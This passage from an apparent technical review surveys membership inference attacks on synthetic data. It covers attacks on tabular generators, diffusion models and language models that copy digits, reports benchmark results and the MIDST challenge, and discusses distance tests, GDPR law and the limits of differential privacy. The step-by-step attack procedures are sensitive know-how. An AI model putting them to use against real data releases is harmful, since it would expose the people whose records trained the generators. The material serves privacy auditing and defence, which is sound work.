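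DOMIAS needs the release and reference data but no shadow generators. In tests on California housing data, it beat the earlier attacks LOGAN, Monte Carlo and GAN-Leaks. It worked best when the generator had few training records or trained for a long time, both of which encourage overfitting. The reference data may not have to be real, since Ward and colleagues cite evidence in *Synth-MIA* that an artificial reference set built from histograms also improves the attack.

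In *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025) argue that DOMIAS tests the wrong hypothesis. It tests whether the target lies in a crowded region of the release, but the attacker wants to know whether the target's record helped to produce the release. They propose a different attack, Gen-LRA.

1. Estimate the density p_R from the reference data.
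2. Add the target to the reference data and estimate the density again.
3. Find the ten synthetic records closest to the target.
4. For each of them, subtract the logarithm of the first density from the logarithm of the second, and add up the differences.

A high score means that the synthetic records near the target are easier to explain if the target is included. Ward and colleagues show that the score is approximately

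1/(m + 1) × Σ [K(s − x) / p_R(s) − 1],

where m is the number of reference records, the sum runs over the ten synthetic records s, and K is the bell curve placed on the target x. A synthetic record adds most to the score when it is close to the target and in a region where reference records are rare. A near-copy of an ordinary person therefore adds little.

They tested the attack on simulated data with 500 training records. Each synthetic record had a 50% chance of being a noisy copy of a random training record, and was otherwise a fresh draw from the population. When the copies were nearly exact, DOMIAS, a simple distance attack and a version of Gen-LRA using only the closest synthetic record all found about 40% of members without a false alarm. This was close to the most they could find, because 250 random copies of 500 records leave about 61% of the records uncopied. With noisier copies,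 no single synthetic record was a reliable clue, and pooling ten of them worked best. With very noisy copies, every attack failed.

On 1,525 real releases, Gen-LRA had the highest AUC of nine attacks in 38.6% of cases, more than twice as often as any other. But the margins were small. In the hundred releases with the most leakage, its mean AUC was 0.589, compared with 0.579 for an attack that only measures the distance from the target to the nearest synthetic record.

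None of the nine attacks used shadow models, so the benchmark does not measure how much an attacker loses by not knowing the generator. Ward and colleagues consider a comparison with shadow-model attacks irrelevant to most releases, because a data holder can defeat such attacks by keeping the algorithm secret. But secrecy only works if the attacker cannot guess the algorithm. An attacker could train shadow generators of each common type, as Salem and colleagues did with classifiers. That would multiply the computing needed but might still be feasible for a single target.

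### Using the statistics a generator selects

Golob, Pentyala and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data*, instead used detailed knowledge of the algorithm to save computing. Their attack, MAMA-MIA, targets generators that work from marginals, which are tables of how often each combination of values occurs in a few columns. One such generator, MST, selects pairs of strongly related columns and measures how often their values occur together. For a table with 15 columns it selects 14 pairs, just enough to link all the columns. It builds the whole release from these measurements, so an attacker who knows which pairs it selected can look for traces of the target in those pairs.

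1. The attacker runs the algorithm on 50 random samples of the reference data, stopping each run once it has selected its marginals.
2. They count how often each marginal comes up. If the algorithm selects age and income in 48 of the 50 runs, the holder's run very probably selected them too.
3. For each marginal F, they divide the frequency of the target's values in the release by their frequency in the reference data. They weight each ratio by the count w_F from step 2 and add them up:

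score(t) = Σ w_F × P_S(t_F) / P_R(t_F).

This is the DOMIAS ratio, computed only on the combinations of columns that the generator probably used. The attacker needs reference data and a modifiable implementation of the algorithm. *TAMIS* (2025) points out that they also need all of the generator's settings.

Golob and colleagues compared the attack with shadow modelling on demographic data, using training sets of 1,000 people and randomly chosen targets. All three generators were differentially private with ε = 10. The shadow attack used counting queries and 4,000 shadow datasets.

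| Generator | AUC, shadow attack | AUC, MAMA-MIA | Time, shadow attack | Time, MAMA-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MST | 0.599 | 0.614 | 1.8 days | 14 minutes |
| PrivBayes | 0.565 | 0.578 | 6.4 hours | 11 seconds |
| Private-GSD | 0.498 | 0.612 | 8.9 days | 6 minutes |

The differences in AUC for MST and PrivBayes are too small to mean much, since scores varied by about 0.1 between trials and there were only 30. On Private-GSD, MAMA-MIA was clearly better. In a similar test with 500 shadow datasets, DOMIAS did not do significantly better than guessing on any of the three generators.

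The attackers had unusually good reference data because their population file included the training records, although these were not marked. Golob and colleagues also ran tests in which the reference data included none of the training records.

The objection about computing is weaker because one collection of shadow generators can serve every target. The study did this by putting each target in a different random half of the shadow training sets, as LiRA does. The estimate of 250 days for 1,000 people assumes new shadow generators for each person. The holder would still have to train an attack classifier for each person, but this takes far less computing than training generators.

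A holder who uses MST can make MAMA-MIA less effective by selecting some marginals by hand, because the attacker's simulated runs cannot reproduce those choices. Ward and colleagues cite MAMA-MIA as a reason to disclose as little as possible about how a release was made. This advice conflicts with researchers' need to know how the data were made so they can judge which analyses the data can support.

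### An audit with two training runs

Scassola and colleagues designed ReMIA for data holders who want to test a generator with little computing. They work at Aindo, whose own generator was among those they tested.

The holder trains the generator on two sets of people, which may partly overlap, and produces a synthetic table from each. The holder then trains a neural network to tell which table a synthetic row came from, deliberately overtraining it until it separates the two tables almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The holder uses this network to predict which training set each real person belonged to. If the tables contained only patterns common to the whole population, these predictions would be no better than chance.

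An outsider would never face this choice between two training sets, and Scassola and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up realism for efficiency. ReMIA needs two training runs and at most as many extra records as the training set contains, while their shadow attack needed 1,200 runs and 20 to 74 times as many extra records.

They tested the shadow attack on the most isolated person in each dataset and on a typical person, whose distance to their neighbours was the median. The table shows the AUC on the Adult data.

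| Generator | DOMIAS | ReMIA | Shadow attack, typical person | Shadow attack, most isolated person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayNet | 0.784 | 0.794 | 0.820 | 0.828 |
| Synthpop | 0.595 | 0.674 | 0.669 | 0.790 |
| Aindo | 0.542 | 0.601 | 0.544 | 0.633 |
| ARF (random forests) | 0.533 | 0.592 | 0.512 | 0.626 |
| CTGAN | 0.510 | 0.533 | 0.542 | 0.592 |

ReMIA is about as sensitive as the best membership attacks, as Scassola and colleagues conclude, but only for typical people. The shadow attack's AUC was on average 0.01 lower than ReMIA's for the typical person but 0.16 higher for the most isolated one, across all the datasets and generators on which the researchers ran both.

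ReMIA also failed to show which generators were most dangerous for isolated people. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the shadow attack's results on typical people, but only 0.17 with its results on isolated people. The second figure is uncertain because it comes from 21 combinations of dataset and generator, with one isolated person per dataset. Still, a data holder who picks the generator with the lowest ReMIA score has little reason to think it protects isolated people best.

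DOMIAS did better here than in Golob and colleagues' test, probably because most of these generators had no differential privacy. It still scored below the shadow attack on the isolated person for every generator in the table.

### Distance to the closest record

Many companies and researchers check the privacy of synthetic data without running an attack, by measuring the distance from each synthetic record to the closest real one (DCR). *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) describes how vendors turn this distance into a privacy test.

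1. For each synthetic record, find the closest training record. The distance usually combines the differences between numerical values with the number of categories that differ.
2. Do the same for a set of real people who were not in the training data.
3. Compare the 5th percentiles of the two lists of distances. The release passes if the synthetic figure is at least as large as the figure for real people.

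The generator cannot have copied the held-out people's records, so their distances show how close two records come by chance. Some vendors also count exact matches, or compare the distance to the closest record with the distance to the second closest. All these checks are very quick, and Scassola and colleagues' version took less than 0.2 seconds.

Yao and colleagues ran the test on releases from IndHist, BayNet and CTGAN, using three datasets. They then attacked the 100 most isolated people in each dataset with counting queries and 1,000 shadow models. In seven of the nine combinations of dataset and generator, every release passed a strict version of the test that included all three measures. Yet the attack's AUC exceeded 0.8 for some people. With BayNet on the census data, 12% of releases failed the strict test, but the attack worked equally well on those that passed.

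They also attacked all 1,000 people in one Adult dataset with BayNet. The AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 people and at least 0.6 for 200. Every release passed, and changing the percentile made no difference. The count of 54 measures how common high risk is more directly than the earlier estimate of 15 in 1,000, which came from a bell curve fitted to results for Synthpop.

The test can miss a revealing value, as it did for the most exposed person in these experiments, the only one in the Adult data whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". That value appeared in 92% of CTGAN's releases when the model was trained on this person's record and in none when it was not, so an attacker who only looked for the value would be right 96% of the time. But the synthetic records with this value were not the ones closest to the target. The distance gives every column the same weight, so one revealing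 value makes little difference if the others do not match.

This example exaggerates what a real attacker could learn. The experiment replaced the target with other people from the Adult data, none of whom came from the Netherlands. Many people in the United States do come from there, and any of them could have caused the value to appear in the release. The example still shows that distance is a poor guide to this kind of leak. A data holder could find such leaks by listing values that occur only once.

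*Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* adds that the 5th percentile guarantees nothing about the most exposed person, and that the test can raise false alarms. If many real people have nearly identical records, the synthetic records will be close to them even though no individual had much influence on the release.

A generator can even pass the test because its output is bad, since unrealistic records are far from all real ones. The result also depends on which version of the test is used. Scassola and colleagues measured how often training records were closer to the synthetic data than to held-out real data. Their version flagged BayNet on Adult with a score of 76%, where anything well above 50% suggests a leak. However, every BayNet release on the same data passed Yao and colleagues' test.

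Reporting the distances can itself be risky, because they contain information about the real records. Yao and colleagues cite Ganev and De Cristofaro (2025), in which attackers with repeated access to both a generator and its privacy metrics reconstructed entire training records. A single published table gives much less access than this, so the attack matters mainly for companies that let customers generate data and see the privacy scores.

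The distance test has a more modest use as a check for copied training records. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) describes it as protection against training records that someone has altered slightly and presented as synthetic. *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data* (Mendelevitch and Lesh, 2021) used it this way and simulated membership attacks separately. The test is reasonable for this purpose and takes little computing. A failure is a good reason to investigate a release, but the test provides only weak evidence that a release is safe if it passes.

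In *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators*, Pathak, Basak and Jana (2026) estimate how the distance from a person's record to the closest synthetic record is distributed among members and among non-members. They use the two distributions to calculate the probability that a person at a given distance is a member. They report that this method is on average 200,000 times faster than shadow modelling.

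The main version needs the real training data, so only the data holder can use it. Its accuracy ranged from chance, for several generators on the UK census data, to 97.5% for a Bayesian network on Texas hospital data. The second figure is surprisingly high because the training set had over 400,000 patients, and other attacks usually weaken as training sets grow. A version for outsiders has to guess who the members are from the distances alone. Its estimated probability of membership falls steadily as distance increases, so it ranks people in the same order as the plain distance and cannot have a higher AUC.

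### Means "reasonably likely to be used"

How much these assumptions matter legally depends on which attackers a data holder must consider. Recital 26 of the GDPR refers to all the means that the holder "or another person" is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. Relevant factors include cost, time, available technology and technological developments. Guépin and colleagues developed their attacks partly with this test in mind, arguing that an attack is more likely in practice if it needs no reference data.

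In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk is insignificant in practice. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the court held that data with names replaced by codes can be personal data for the organisation that has the key but not for a recipient with no reasonable way to identify anyone. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar test into the GDPR's definition of personal data.

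Neither case was about synthetic data, but the reasoning suggests that it matters who receives a release. A hospital that gives a table to one research team under contract can argue that the team has no reference data and no right to run an attack, but it cannot argue this for a table that anyone can download. Ward and colleagues' *Synth-MIA* gives the example of an insurer, which may already hold the target's full record and could use its other customers' records as reference data. A few hours of computing would hardly count as a disproportionate effort.

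The holder's best argument may be that an outsider does not know the algorithm, but that argument fails if the documentation names the software. Golob and colleagues suggest that attacks needing as little computing as theirs may affect whether data count as anonymous. A holder also has to allow for future attacks that need even less computing, because it cannot take back a table once people have downloaded it.

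## What changes with diffusion models, language models and linked tables?

Attacks based on counting queries and density comparisons work on synthetic tables from any generator. The way newer generators build rows may leave traces that these attacks miss. Many organisations also keep each person's data in several linked tables.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, an algorithm mixes a real record x₀ with random noise ε,

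x_t = √a_t × x₀ + √(1 − a_t) × ε,

and a neural network tries to predict ε from the result. The number a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the time step t increases, so the record gradually disappears. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted noise and the true noise. To produce a row, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. (Categorical columns need a different kind of noise.) Training has adjusted the network to its training records, so its loss on them may be lower than on new ones.

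A language model writes a row as text, such as "age 29, income 14200.50". It produces one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The data holder can fine-tune a model on the whole table, or put some real rows in a prompt and ask for more. Either way, the model may repeat a long run of digits from a real record, even if the rest of the row looks different from that record.

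### The MIDST challenge

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, ran a competition to attack diffusion models. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) reports over 700 submissions from 71 participants. The data were about a million transactions from a Czech bank. Half of the candidate transactions had been in a generator's training data, and participants had to estimate the probability that each one had.

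Participants in all four tracks had the generator's synthetic output, and those in the two white-box tracks also had its parameters. One white-box track and one black-box track used a single table, and the other two used linked tables. The organisers supplied 30 shadow models with known training records, and ranked the entries on 20 further models. The score was the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10%, so guessing would score 10%.

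| Track | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, single table | 46% | 39% |
| White-box, linked tables | 35% | Not clearly above chance |
| Black-box, single table | 25% | 22% |
| Black-box, linked tables | 23% | 20% |

These generators clearly leak, but a false positive rate of 10% is a hundred times the rate that Carlini and colleagues recommend. If one candidate in a hundred were a member, only about 2.5% of the candidates that the best black-box attack labelled "in" would be members. The organisers also used the true answers to set each entry's threshold, as in most earlier evaluations.

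A team from Carnegie Mellon University won all four tracks. In *Winning the MIDST Challenge*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) report that they first tried SecMI, a leading attack on image generators, but it did hardly better than guessing on tables. They got better results with a simpler method, which added one fixed sample of noise to the target record at one time step and measured the model's loss. On TabDDPM, the single-table generator, this detected 25% of members at the competition's false positive rate. Late time steps were useless because the noise had erased almost all of the record.

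The result depended heavily on the noise sample. With the best of 1,000 samples, the attack detected 36% of members, but an attacker would not know which sample to choose. Wu and colleagues therefore measured the loss with 300 noise samples at each of seven time steps, and used the shadow models to train a small neural network that turns the resulting 2,100 losses into a membership score. This raised the detection rate to 45%.

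In the black-box tracks, they had no access to the original model, so they trained a new diffusion model on the released synthetic table and measured the loss on that. The new model never sees the real records, so it can only pick up traces of them that remain in the synthetic table. The membership advantage on a single table fell from 0.36 with the original model's parameters to 0.15 with the new model.

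As in the original attack on classifiers, each shadow model supplies thousands of labelled examples, and the attacker uses the same attack classifier for all targets. The attack therefore needs far fewer shadow models than an attack that uses counting queries, but its classifier learns nothing specific to any one target.

### Predicting each column from the others

*MIA-EPT* describes the attack that came second in the black-box track with linked tables. The attack is based on the idea that a member's values should be easier to predict from the release than a non-member's.

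1. The attacker trains shadow diffusion models on reference data and samples a synthetic table from each.
2. For every column of each table, they train a model to predict it from the other columns.
3. They take real records known to be members or non-members of each shadow model, hide one value at a time, predict it and note the error.
4. They train an attack classifier on these errors, together with the true and predicted values.
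5. They train column predictors on the real release, compute the same features for the target record and apply the attack classifier.

Suppose the target is the widowed farm worker in his twenties. If his record led the generator to produce more young widowed farm workers, a prediction model trained on the release is more likely to guess his occupation correctly from his age and marital status. The attacker must learn from the shadow models how small the prediction errors usually are for members. Once the attack classifier is trained, the attacker only needs to train ordinary prediction models to attack a new release, whereas Wu and colleagues train another diffusion model for each release.

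In its developers' tests, MIA-EPT detected 20.4% of members for TabDDPM, 15.0% for TabSyn and 22.0% for ClavaDDPM, which generates linked tables, all at a false positive rate of 10%. Wu and colleagues' method detected 24.9% for TabDDPM and 22.4% for ClavaDDPM. The MIA-EPT figures are probably a little high, because the developers picked the best of several feature sets using the same five test models. The competition's 20% is more reliable because it was measured on models whose membership labels were hidden.

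The attack is described as model-agnostic, but only its last step is, because the attacker has to know the generator's architecture to train the shadow models.

### What makes a diffusion model leak more?

Vector Institute's *Privacy Potions for Production* reports a follow-up with four companies, which repeated the winning attack under different conditions. Training set size made a large difference.

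| Training records | Members detected, white-box | Members detected, black-box |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 60.7% | 36.0% |
| 10,000 | 57.0% | 34.0% |
| 20,000 | 43.0% | 24.0% |
| 50,000 | 19.1% | 11.0% |
| 100,000 | 13.9% | 10.0% |

With 100,000 records, the black-box attack did no better than guessing. Some of this improvement in privacy may come from less training per record, because the model processed each record less often in a larger dataset if the number of training steps stayed the same. In a separate test, the white-box detection rate rose from 9.9% after 5,000 steps to 51.5% after 500,000. These results are averages, so a few isolated people may still be exposed in the largest dataset.

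Small models leaked less. With the same number of training steps, the black-box attack detected 13.4% of members for the smallest network and 25.2% for the default one, but enlarging the network beyond the default barely increased detection. The quality of the synthetic data was not clearly related to model size, so a data holder may be able to use a smaller network without losing much quality.

The attack still worked when the attacker's reference data was poor. The researchers replaced half of the features with random values, and in another test drew every column independently. The black-box results barely changed, and the white-box detection rate never fell below 41%. Shokri and colleagues had found a similar result when they trained shadow models on records of shoppers with randomly assembled purchases. Using more than a handful of shadow models helped little.

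### Digits copied into generated tables

In *When Tables Leak*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for copied digits in tables written by language models. Their attack, LevAtt, is no-box, trains no shadow models and, unlike Gen-LRA, needs no reference data. The attacker writes the target record and every synthetic row as strings, then finds the row with the smallest Levenshtein distance to the target. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. The smaller the distance to the closest row, the more likely the target was a member.

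Suppose the target's hospital bill is 48213.07 and a synthetic row contains 8213.07. The strings differ by one character, but the amounts differ by 40,000, so an attack that compares amounts would miss the similarity.

In the first set of tests, Ward and colleagues gave each model 32, 64 or 128 real rows in its context and had it generate the same number of new rows. The rows in the context were the "members". The researchers used 35 public datasets and ran each model 315 times.

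| Model | Mean AUC, all runs | Mean AUC, 20 leakiest runs | Members found with no false alarms, 20 leakiest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.97 | 64% |
| TabPFN-v2 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1% |

In one run with 128 rows of baseball data, LevAtt separated members from non-members perfectly, while attacks based on numerical distance failed. Leakage was generally worse when the model was given fewer rows. The averages for the 20 leakiest runs describe bad cases rather than typical ones. Each run also had too few non-members for an absence of false alarms to establish a very low false positive rate.

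Ward and colleagues attribute the leakage to memorised strings of digits. This is plausible for LLaMA but less convincing for TabPFN-v2, a model trained specifically on tables, because it processes numerical values instead of writing them out as text. The perfect score for TabPFN-v2 more likely reflects copied values.

Fine-tuned models leaked less. RealTabFormer, which is based on GPT-2, leaked the most of these, with an AUC between 0.59 and 0.70 on five datasets. Its training includes a safeguard based on the numerical distance between synthetic and real records, which can miss repeated digits, as in the hospital bill example. The other fine-tuned language models without differential privacy scored between 0.50 and 0.64. LevAtt did no better than chance on CTGAN and a variational autoencoder, neither of which writes rows as text.

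Publishing more synthetic rows made membership easier to infer. On one dataset, the attack's AUC against RealTabFormer was about 0.20 higher when the release was ten times the size of the training set than when it was the same size. In simulated data, records with longer strings of digits were easier to detect, up to about 100 digits per row. Account numbers, timestamps and precise measurements may therefore be particularly risky to include.

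Ward and colleagues tested two defences. The first replaces digits at random after the table is generated, which weakened the attack but badly distorted the data. The second, the Tendency-based Logit Processor, works during generation. A language model gives each candidate for the next token a score, called a logit. The defence rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1, raises each to the power 1/t, and converts them back to the original scale. With t = 2, a score of 0.25 becomes 0.5 while a score of 1 stays the same, so the model picks the highest-scoring digit less often.

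On two datasets that RealTabFormer leaked badly, this defence reduced the AUC from as much as 0.79 to about 0.55 and barely changed one measure of how closely the synthetic data matched the real data. But the researchers increased t until LevAtt's score fell below a chosen limit, so success against LevAtt was guaranteed. They did not test attackers who know about the defence. A data holder also needs control over how the model picks its tokens, which companies that offer models online may not allow.

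### Synthetic text

Comparing strings is less useful for free text, because the same information can appear in many different words. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) planted artificial sequences, called canaries, in collections of film reviews and news articles. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on each collection and used it to generate a synthetic collection of the same size.

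They compared two attackers. One could query the fine-tuned model for the probability of a canary. The other had only the synthetic text, and estimated the canary's probability from how often each word follows another in that text. Both divided this probability by its average over four reference models, which served as shadow models. Each canary was in the training data of two of them.

The table shows the AUC when every planted canary appeared 12 times in the training data. The ordinary canaries were real reviews or articles, while a language model generated the unusual ones to be hard to predict.

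| Collection | Canary | AUC, access to the model | AUC, synthetic text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Ordinary | 0.911 | 0.741 |
| Film reviews | Unusual | 0.999 | 0.620 |
| News | Ordinary | 0.993 | 0.676 |
| News | Unusual | 0.996 | 0.654 |

A model memorises an unusual canary strongly because it must store specific details to predict it. But the prompts used to generate the synthetic text are for ordinary reviews or articles, and the model mostly picks likely words. It rarely writes the strange opening that would lead it into the canary, so the memorised details stay out of the text. As Meeus and colleagues made the canaries less predictable, the attack on the model kept improving, while the attack on the synthetic text eventually fell to chance.

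They therefore designed canaries with an ordinary opening, which the model can generate by itself, and an unusual ending, which gives it something specific to memorise. For film reviews, with each canary planted 16 times, the AUC was 0.760 when the first 30 of 50 words were ordinary, compared with 0.673 for a wholly artificial canary and 0.741 for a real review. For news, the best AUC was 0.716, with 20 ordinary words, compared with 0.692 for a wholly artificial canary and 0.676 for a real article.

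The improvement is modest, and it disappeared under a stricter test. At a false positive rate of 1%, real reviews were the easiest canaries to detect among the film reviews, and wholly artificial canaries were the easiest in the news collection. These results are based on only about five false alarms, so the order could easily be due to chance.

The synthetic text contained hardly any copying. On average, 29.6 of the two-word sequences in a film-review canary appeared in the synthetic text when the canary was in the training data, and 28.0 when it was not. Eight-word sequences almost never appeared in either case. The attack relied on many slight changes in word frequencies, which a search for copied passages would miss.

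An outsider would find this attack much harder, because the reference models were trained on the same real texts as the attacked model, with only the canaries varying. A real person's text would also probably not appear 16 times. Meeus and colleagues estimate that a canary has to appear 8 to 16 times as often to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the model. The experiment is useful to a data holder testing a system, provided the canaries can influence what it writes, since an audit with only very strange canaries could miss a leak in the release.

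### People spread over several tables

A bank might keep one row per customer in one table and hundreds of rows of that customer's payments in another. Those payments can form a unique combination even if each one is ordinary. An attacker can pool weak evidence from all these rows. If the data holder includes either all of a person's rows in the training data or none, identifying one row as training data reveals that the rest were used too.

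The MIDST results did not show this advantage. Participants did slightly worse with linked tables, and the winners ignored the additional tables. But the task was to detect single transactions rather than customers, and the linked tables came from a different generator, so comparing the tracks does not isolate the effect of linked tables.

In *Finding Connections*, Ward and colleagues targeted whole customers instead. Their no-box attack, MT-MIA, treats a person's rows as a graph, with a node for each row and an edge for each link. The attacker trains a neural network on the synthetic database to compress each graph into a short list of numbers, from which the network can reconstruct the person's main row and a summary of the linked ones. The attacker then compresses the target's graph the same way and measures its distance to the nearest synthetic person.

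In a first, artificial example, where every member had 100 transactions and every non-member had one, MT-MIA reached an AUC of 0.999, while attacks on a single table did no better than guessing. The example shows that links between tables can carry information, but it doesn't test for memorisation, because the attack would also flag any new customer with 100 transactions.

In the tests on real data, members and non-members came from the same population. Each generator was trained on 1,000 people and all their linked rows. The table compares MT-MIA with the best attack on the main row alone. It shows the share of members each detected with no false alarms, averaged over three runs.

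| Generator | Data | Main row only | MT-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClavaDDPM | California census | 0% | 7% |
| ClavaDDPM | Airline customers | 7% | 17% |
| RelDiff | California census | 0% | 15% |
| RelDiff | Airline customers | 0% | 0% |
| RealTabFormer | California census | 0% | 0% |

For RelDiff on the census data, 15% is about 150 people whom an attack on the main row would have missed. RealTabFormer reproduced the links between tables poorly, so MT-MIA had little to detect.

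MT-MIA did not rank people more accurately overall. Its AUC was lower than that of the best single-table attack in six of the nine combinations of generator and dataset, including 0.69 against 0.79 for ClavaDDPM on the census data. The linked rows seem to expose a minority of people very clearly while adding noise for the rest. The attacker also has to know all of the target's linked rows, as an insurer with a complete claims history might.

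### Learning from other people's linked records

*FERMI* (Mahyar, Shafieinejad and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who has only one row about the target but complete linked records for other people, perhaps from a data breach. The attack builds on the loss measurements of Wu and colleagues.

1. The attacker trains shadow diffusion models on the single table, and others on a merged table that adds columns from the linked tables.
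2. For each shadow record, they measure the losses on both kinds of model.
3. They train a neural network, the mapper, to predict the merged-table losses from the single-table losses.
4. They train an attack classifier on the mapper's predictions.
5. They measure the target's losses on the attacked model and pass them through the mapper and the attack classifier.

The table shows true positive rates at a false positive rate of 10% for white-box attacks on the Czech bank data used in MIDST. The attacker's reference data included all the linked tables. In the last column, the attacked generator was trained on the merged table, and the attacker also had the target's linked information.

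| Generator | Single-table attack | FERMI | Merged-table generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM | 38.8% | 57.2% | 87.6% |
| TabDiff | 25.8% | 39.4% | 43.2% |
| TabSyn | 13.6% | 13.8% | 15.4% |

Mahyar and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 53%, from 25.8% to 39.4% for TabDiff. In a black-box test, with access only to TabDDPM's release of the California census data, FERMI raised the detection rate from 34.8% to 42.4%. The size of this gain is uncertain because the test attacked only five models, with 200 candidates each, and the results varied by several percentage points between models.

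The mapper cannot add information about the target, because its only input is the target's losses on the single-table model. The linked records must instead help the attack learn which patterns in those losses matter. The last column describes a different release, so it does not measure how much more an attacker could learn from the same single-table generator. The generators in that column may have leaked so much more because a merged row has more columns, which makes it more distinctive.

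TabSyn may resist only attacks that measure the diffusion loss. MIA-EPT detected some of its training records from the synthetic release alone, and TabSyn leaked the second most in the earlier benchmark of nine generators. Mahyar and colleagues suggest that TabSyn is protected because it compresses each record before adding noise, but choosing a generator on that basis would be risky.

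## Does differential privacy stop the attack?

Differential privacy limits every attack, known or unknown. In practice, its protection depends on ε and on whether the software meets the assumptions of the proof.

PrivBayes, a differentially private version of BayNet, uses part of its ε to choose which columns depend on which, and the rest to add noise to the frequencies it measures. MST and a later method, AIM, add noise to marginals. Adding or removing one person changes a count by 1, and noise with an average size of 1/ε can hide that change. But a generator that measures 20 tables of counts has to divide ε among them. If the total is 1, each table gets 0.05, and each count is off by 20 on average. An error of that size is small for a count of 400 married patients, but it hides a group of three widowed farm workers.

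### The limit on any attacker

The proof covers the trained generator, but most attackers see only a synthetic table. Sampling cannot weaken the guarantee, because it does not use the real data again. Let T be any set of synthetic tables and let θ stand for a possible trained generator. The probability that dataset D leads to a table in T is

Pr[T | D] = Σ Pr[θ | D] × Pr[T | θ],

where the sum runs over all possible generators. If D′ differs from D in one record, Pr[θ | D] is at most e^ε × Pr[θ | D′] for every θ. The other factor is the same for both datasets, so the whole sum differs by a factor of at most e^ε.

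Now let T be the tables that lead the attacker to guess "in". The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability of such a table when the target is a member, and the false positive rate (FPR) is its probability when the target is not. Therefore

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ,

which is also the starting point in *That which we call private* (2019). Subtracting the false positive rate from both sides gives an advantage of at most (e^ε − 1) × FPR + δ. Since the false positive rate cannot exceed 1, the advantage is at most e^ε − 1 when δ is zero, a limit that Yeom and colleagues proved. At ε = 0.1 this is about 0.105, so the attacker wins the coin-toss game at most 55% of the time. At ε = 1 it is 1.72, which is no limit at all, because an advantage can never exceed 1.

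Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, obtained a tighter limit by applying the definition to the "out" guesses as well:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ.

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

The table shows what these formulas allow when δ is zero.

| ε | Simple limit on advantage | Tighter limit on advantage | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
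|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.050 | 0.11% |
| 1 | None | 0.46 | 0.27% |
| 4 | None | 0.96 | 5.5% |
| 10 | None | 0.9999 | 99.995% |

Differential privacy with ε = 1 limits an attacker who wants very few false alarms to finding fewer than three members in a thousand, but with ε = 10 the guarantee permits almost perfect detection.

*Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that some procedures reach the tighter limit, so no better formula can hold for all procedures. One example publishes only the word "in" or "out" for one person, and the word is correct with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1). At ε = 1 it is correct 73% of the time, which gives an advantage of 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. The limit holds even for an attacker who chooses all the other records.

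These figures assume that ε covers replacing one record with another, as happens in the membership game. For some generators, ε instead covers adding or removing one record. A replacement is then a removal plus an addition, so ε doubles in the formula, and a generator with ε = 1 allows an advantage of up to 0.76.

The proof also assumes that only the target's record differs between the two cases. Humphries and colleagues trained classifiers on data that broke this assumption, for example by taking all the members from one cluster of similar people and the non-members from another. Their attacks sometimes identified members perfectly despite differentially private training. The noise worked as intended, but it is designed to hide one person's record and cannot hide what thousands of members have in common.

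### When the software reads the private data

Stadler and colleagues attacked PrivBayes and PATE-GAN, a differentially private generative adversarial network, with ε set to 0.1. At that value, the simple limit guarantees a privacy gain of at least 0.89, yet two of the five Texas outliers had gains below 0.1. They were almost as easy to detect as if the hospital had published its real records.

The proofs were correct, but the published code did not meet their assumptions. Both generators need the range of every numerical column and the possible categories of every other column before training starts. To make the software easier to use, its developers had it read this information directly from the private data, without adding noise.

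Suppose that only the patient with the $4 million bill has a bill above $400,000. If the code divides the column's range into equal bins, the top bin ends at $4 million when this patient is a member and at or below $400,000 otherwise. The noise hides how many real patients are in each bin, but it also gives some empty bins a positive count, so the generator may produce a few synthetic patients with bills far above $400,000. A single synthetic bill of $3 million would then reveal that the patient is a member.

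Stadler and colleagues repaired the code to take the ranges and categories from elsewhere. For Texas, they used the public description of the dataset and patient records from another year. They had no such source for the Adult data, so they estimated the ranges from the dataset itself and widened them to hide the outliers' exact values. After the repair, most outliers had at least the protection guaranteed at the chosen ε. The remaining shortfalls may have come from other faults in the code, or from correlations between the training data and the data used to set the ranges.

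As with BayNet, keeping the ranges independent of the private data made the synthetic data much less accurate. With PrivBayes at ε = 10, the error in the average accommodation charge rose from $34,000 to $621,000. The true average was about $10,000, so even the smaller error would make the figure useless. Taking the ranges from the private data also failed to protect privacy, since three of the five outliers had gains of 0.35 or less at every ε tested.

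The fault was still common in 2024. Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024), in *What do you want from theory alone?*, audited six implementations of three differentially private generators and found it in four, including versions of PrivBayes and MST. They also found a library that reused its random seed, which made the noise predictable, and a new fault in expert-checked code from a NIST competition. Distance to the closest record detected these problems poorly, with an AUC of about 0.5 in nine tests where counting queries gave at least 0.95.

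### Estimating the ranges privately

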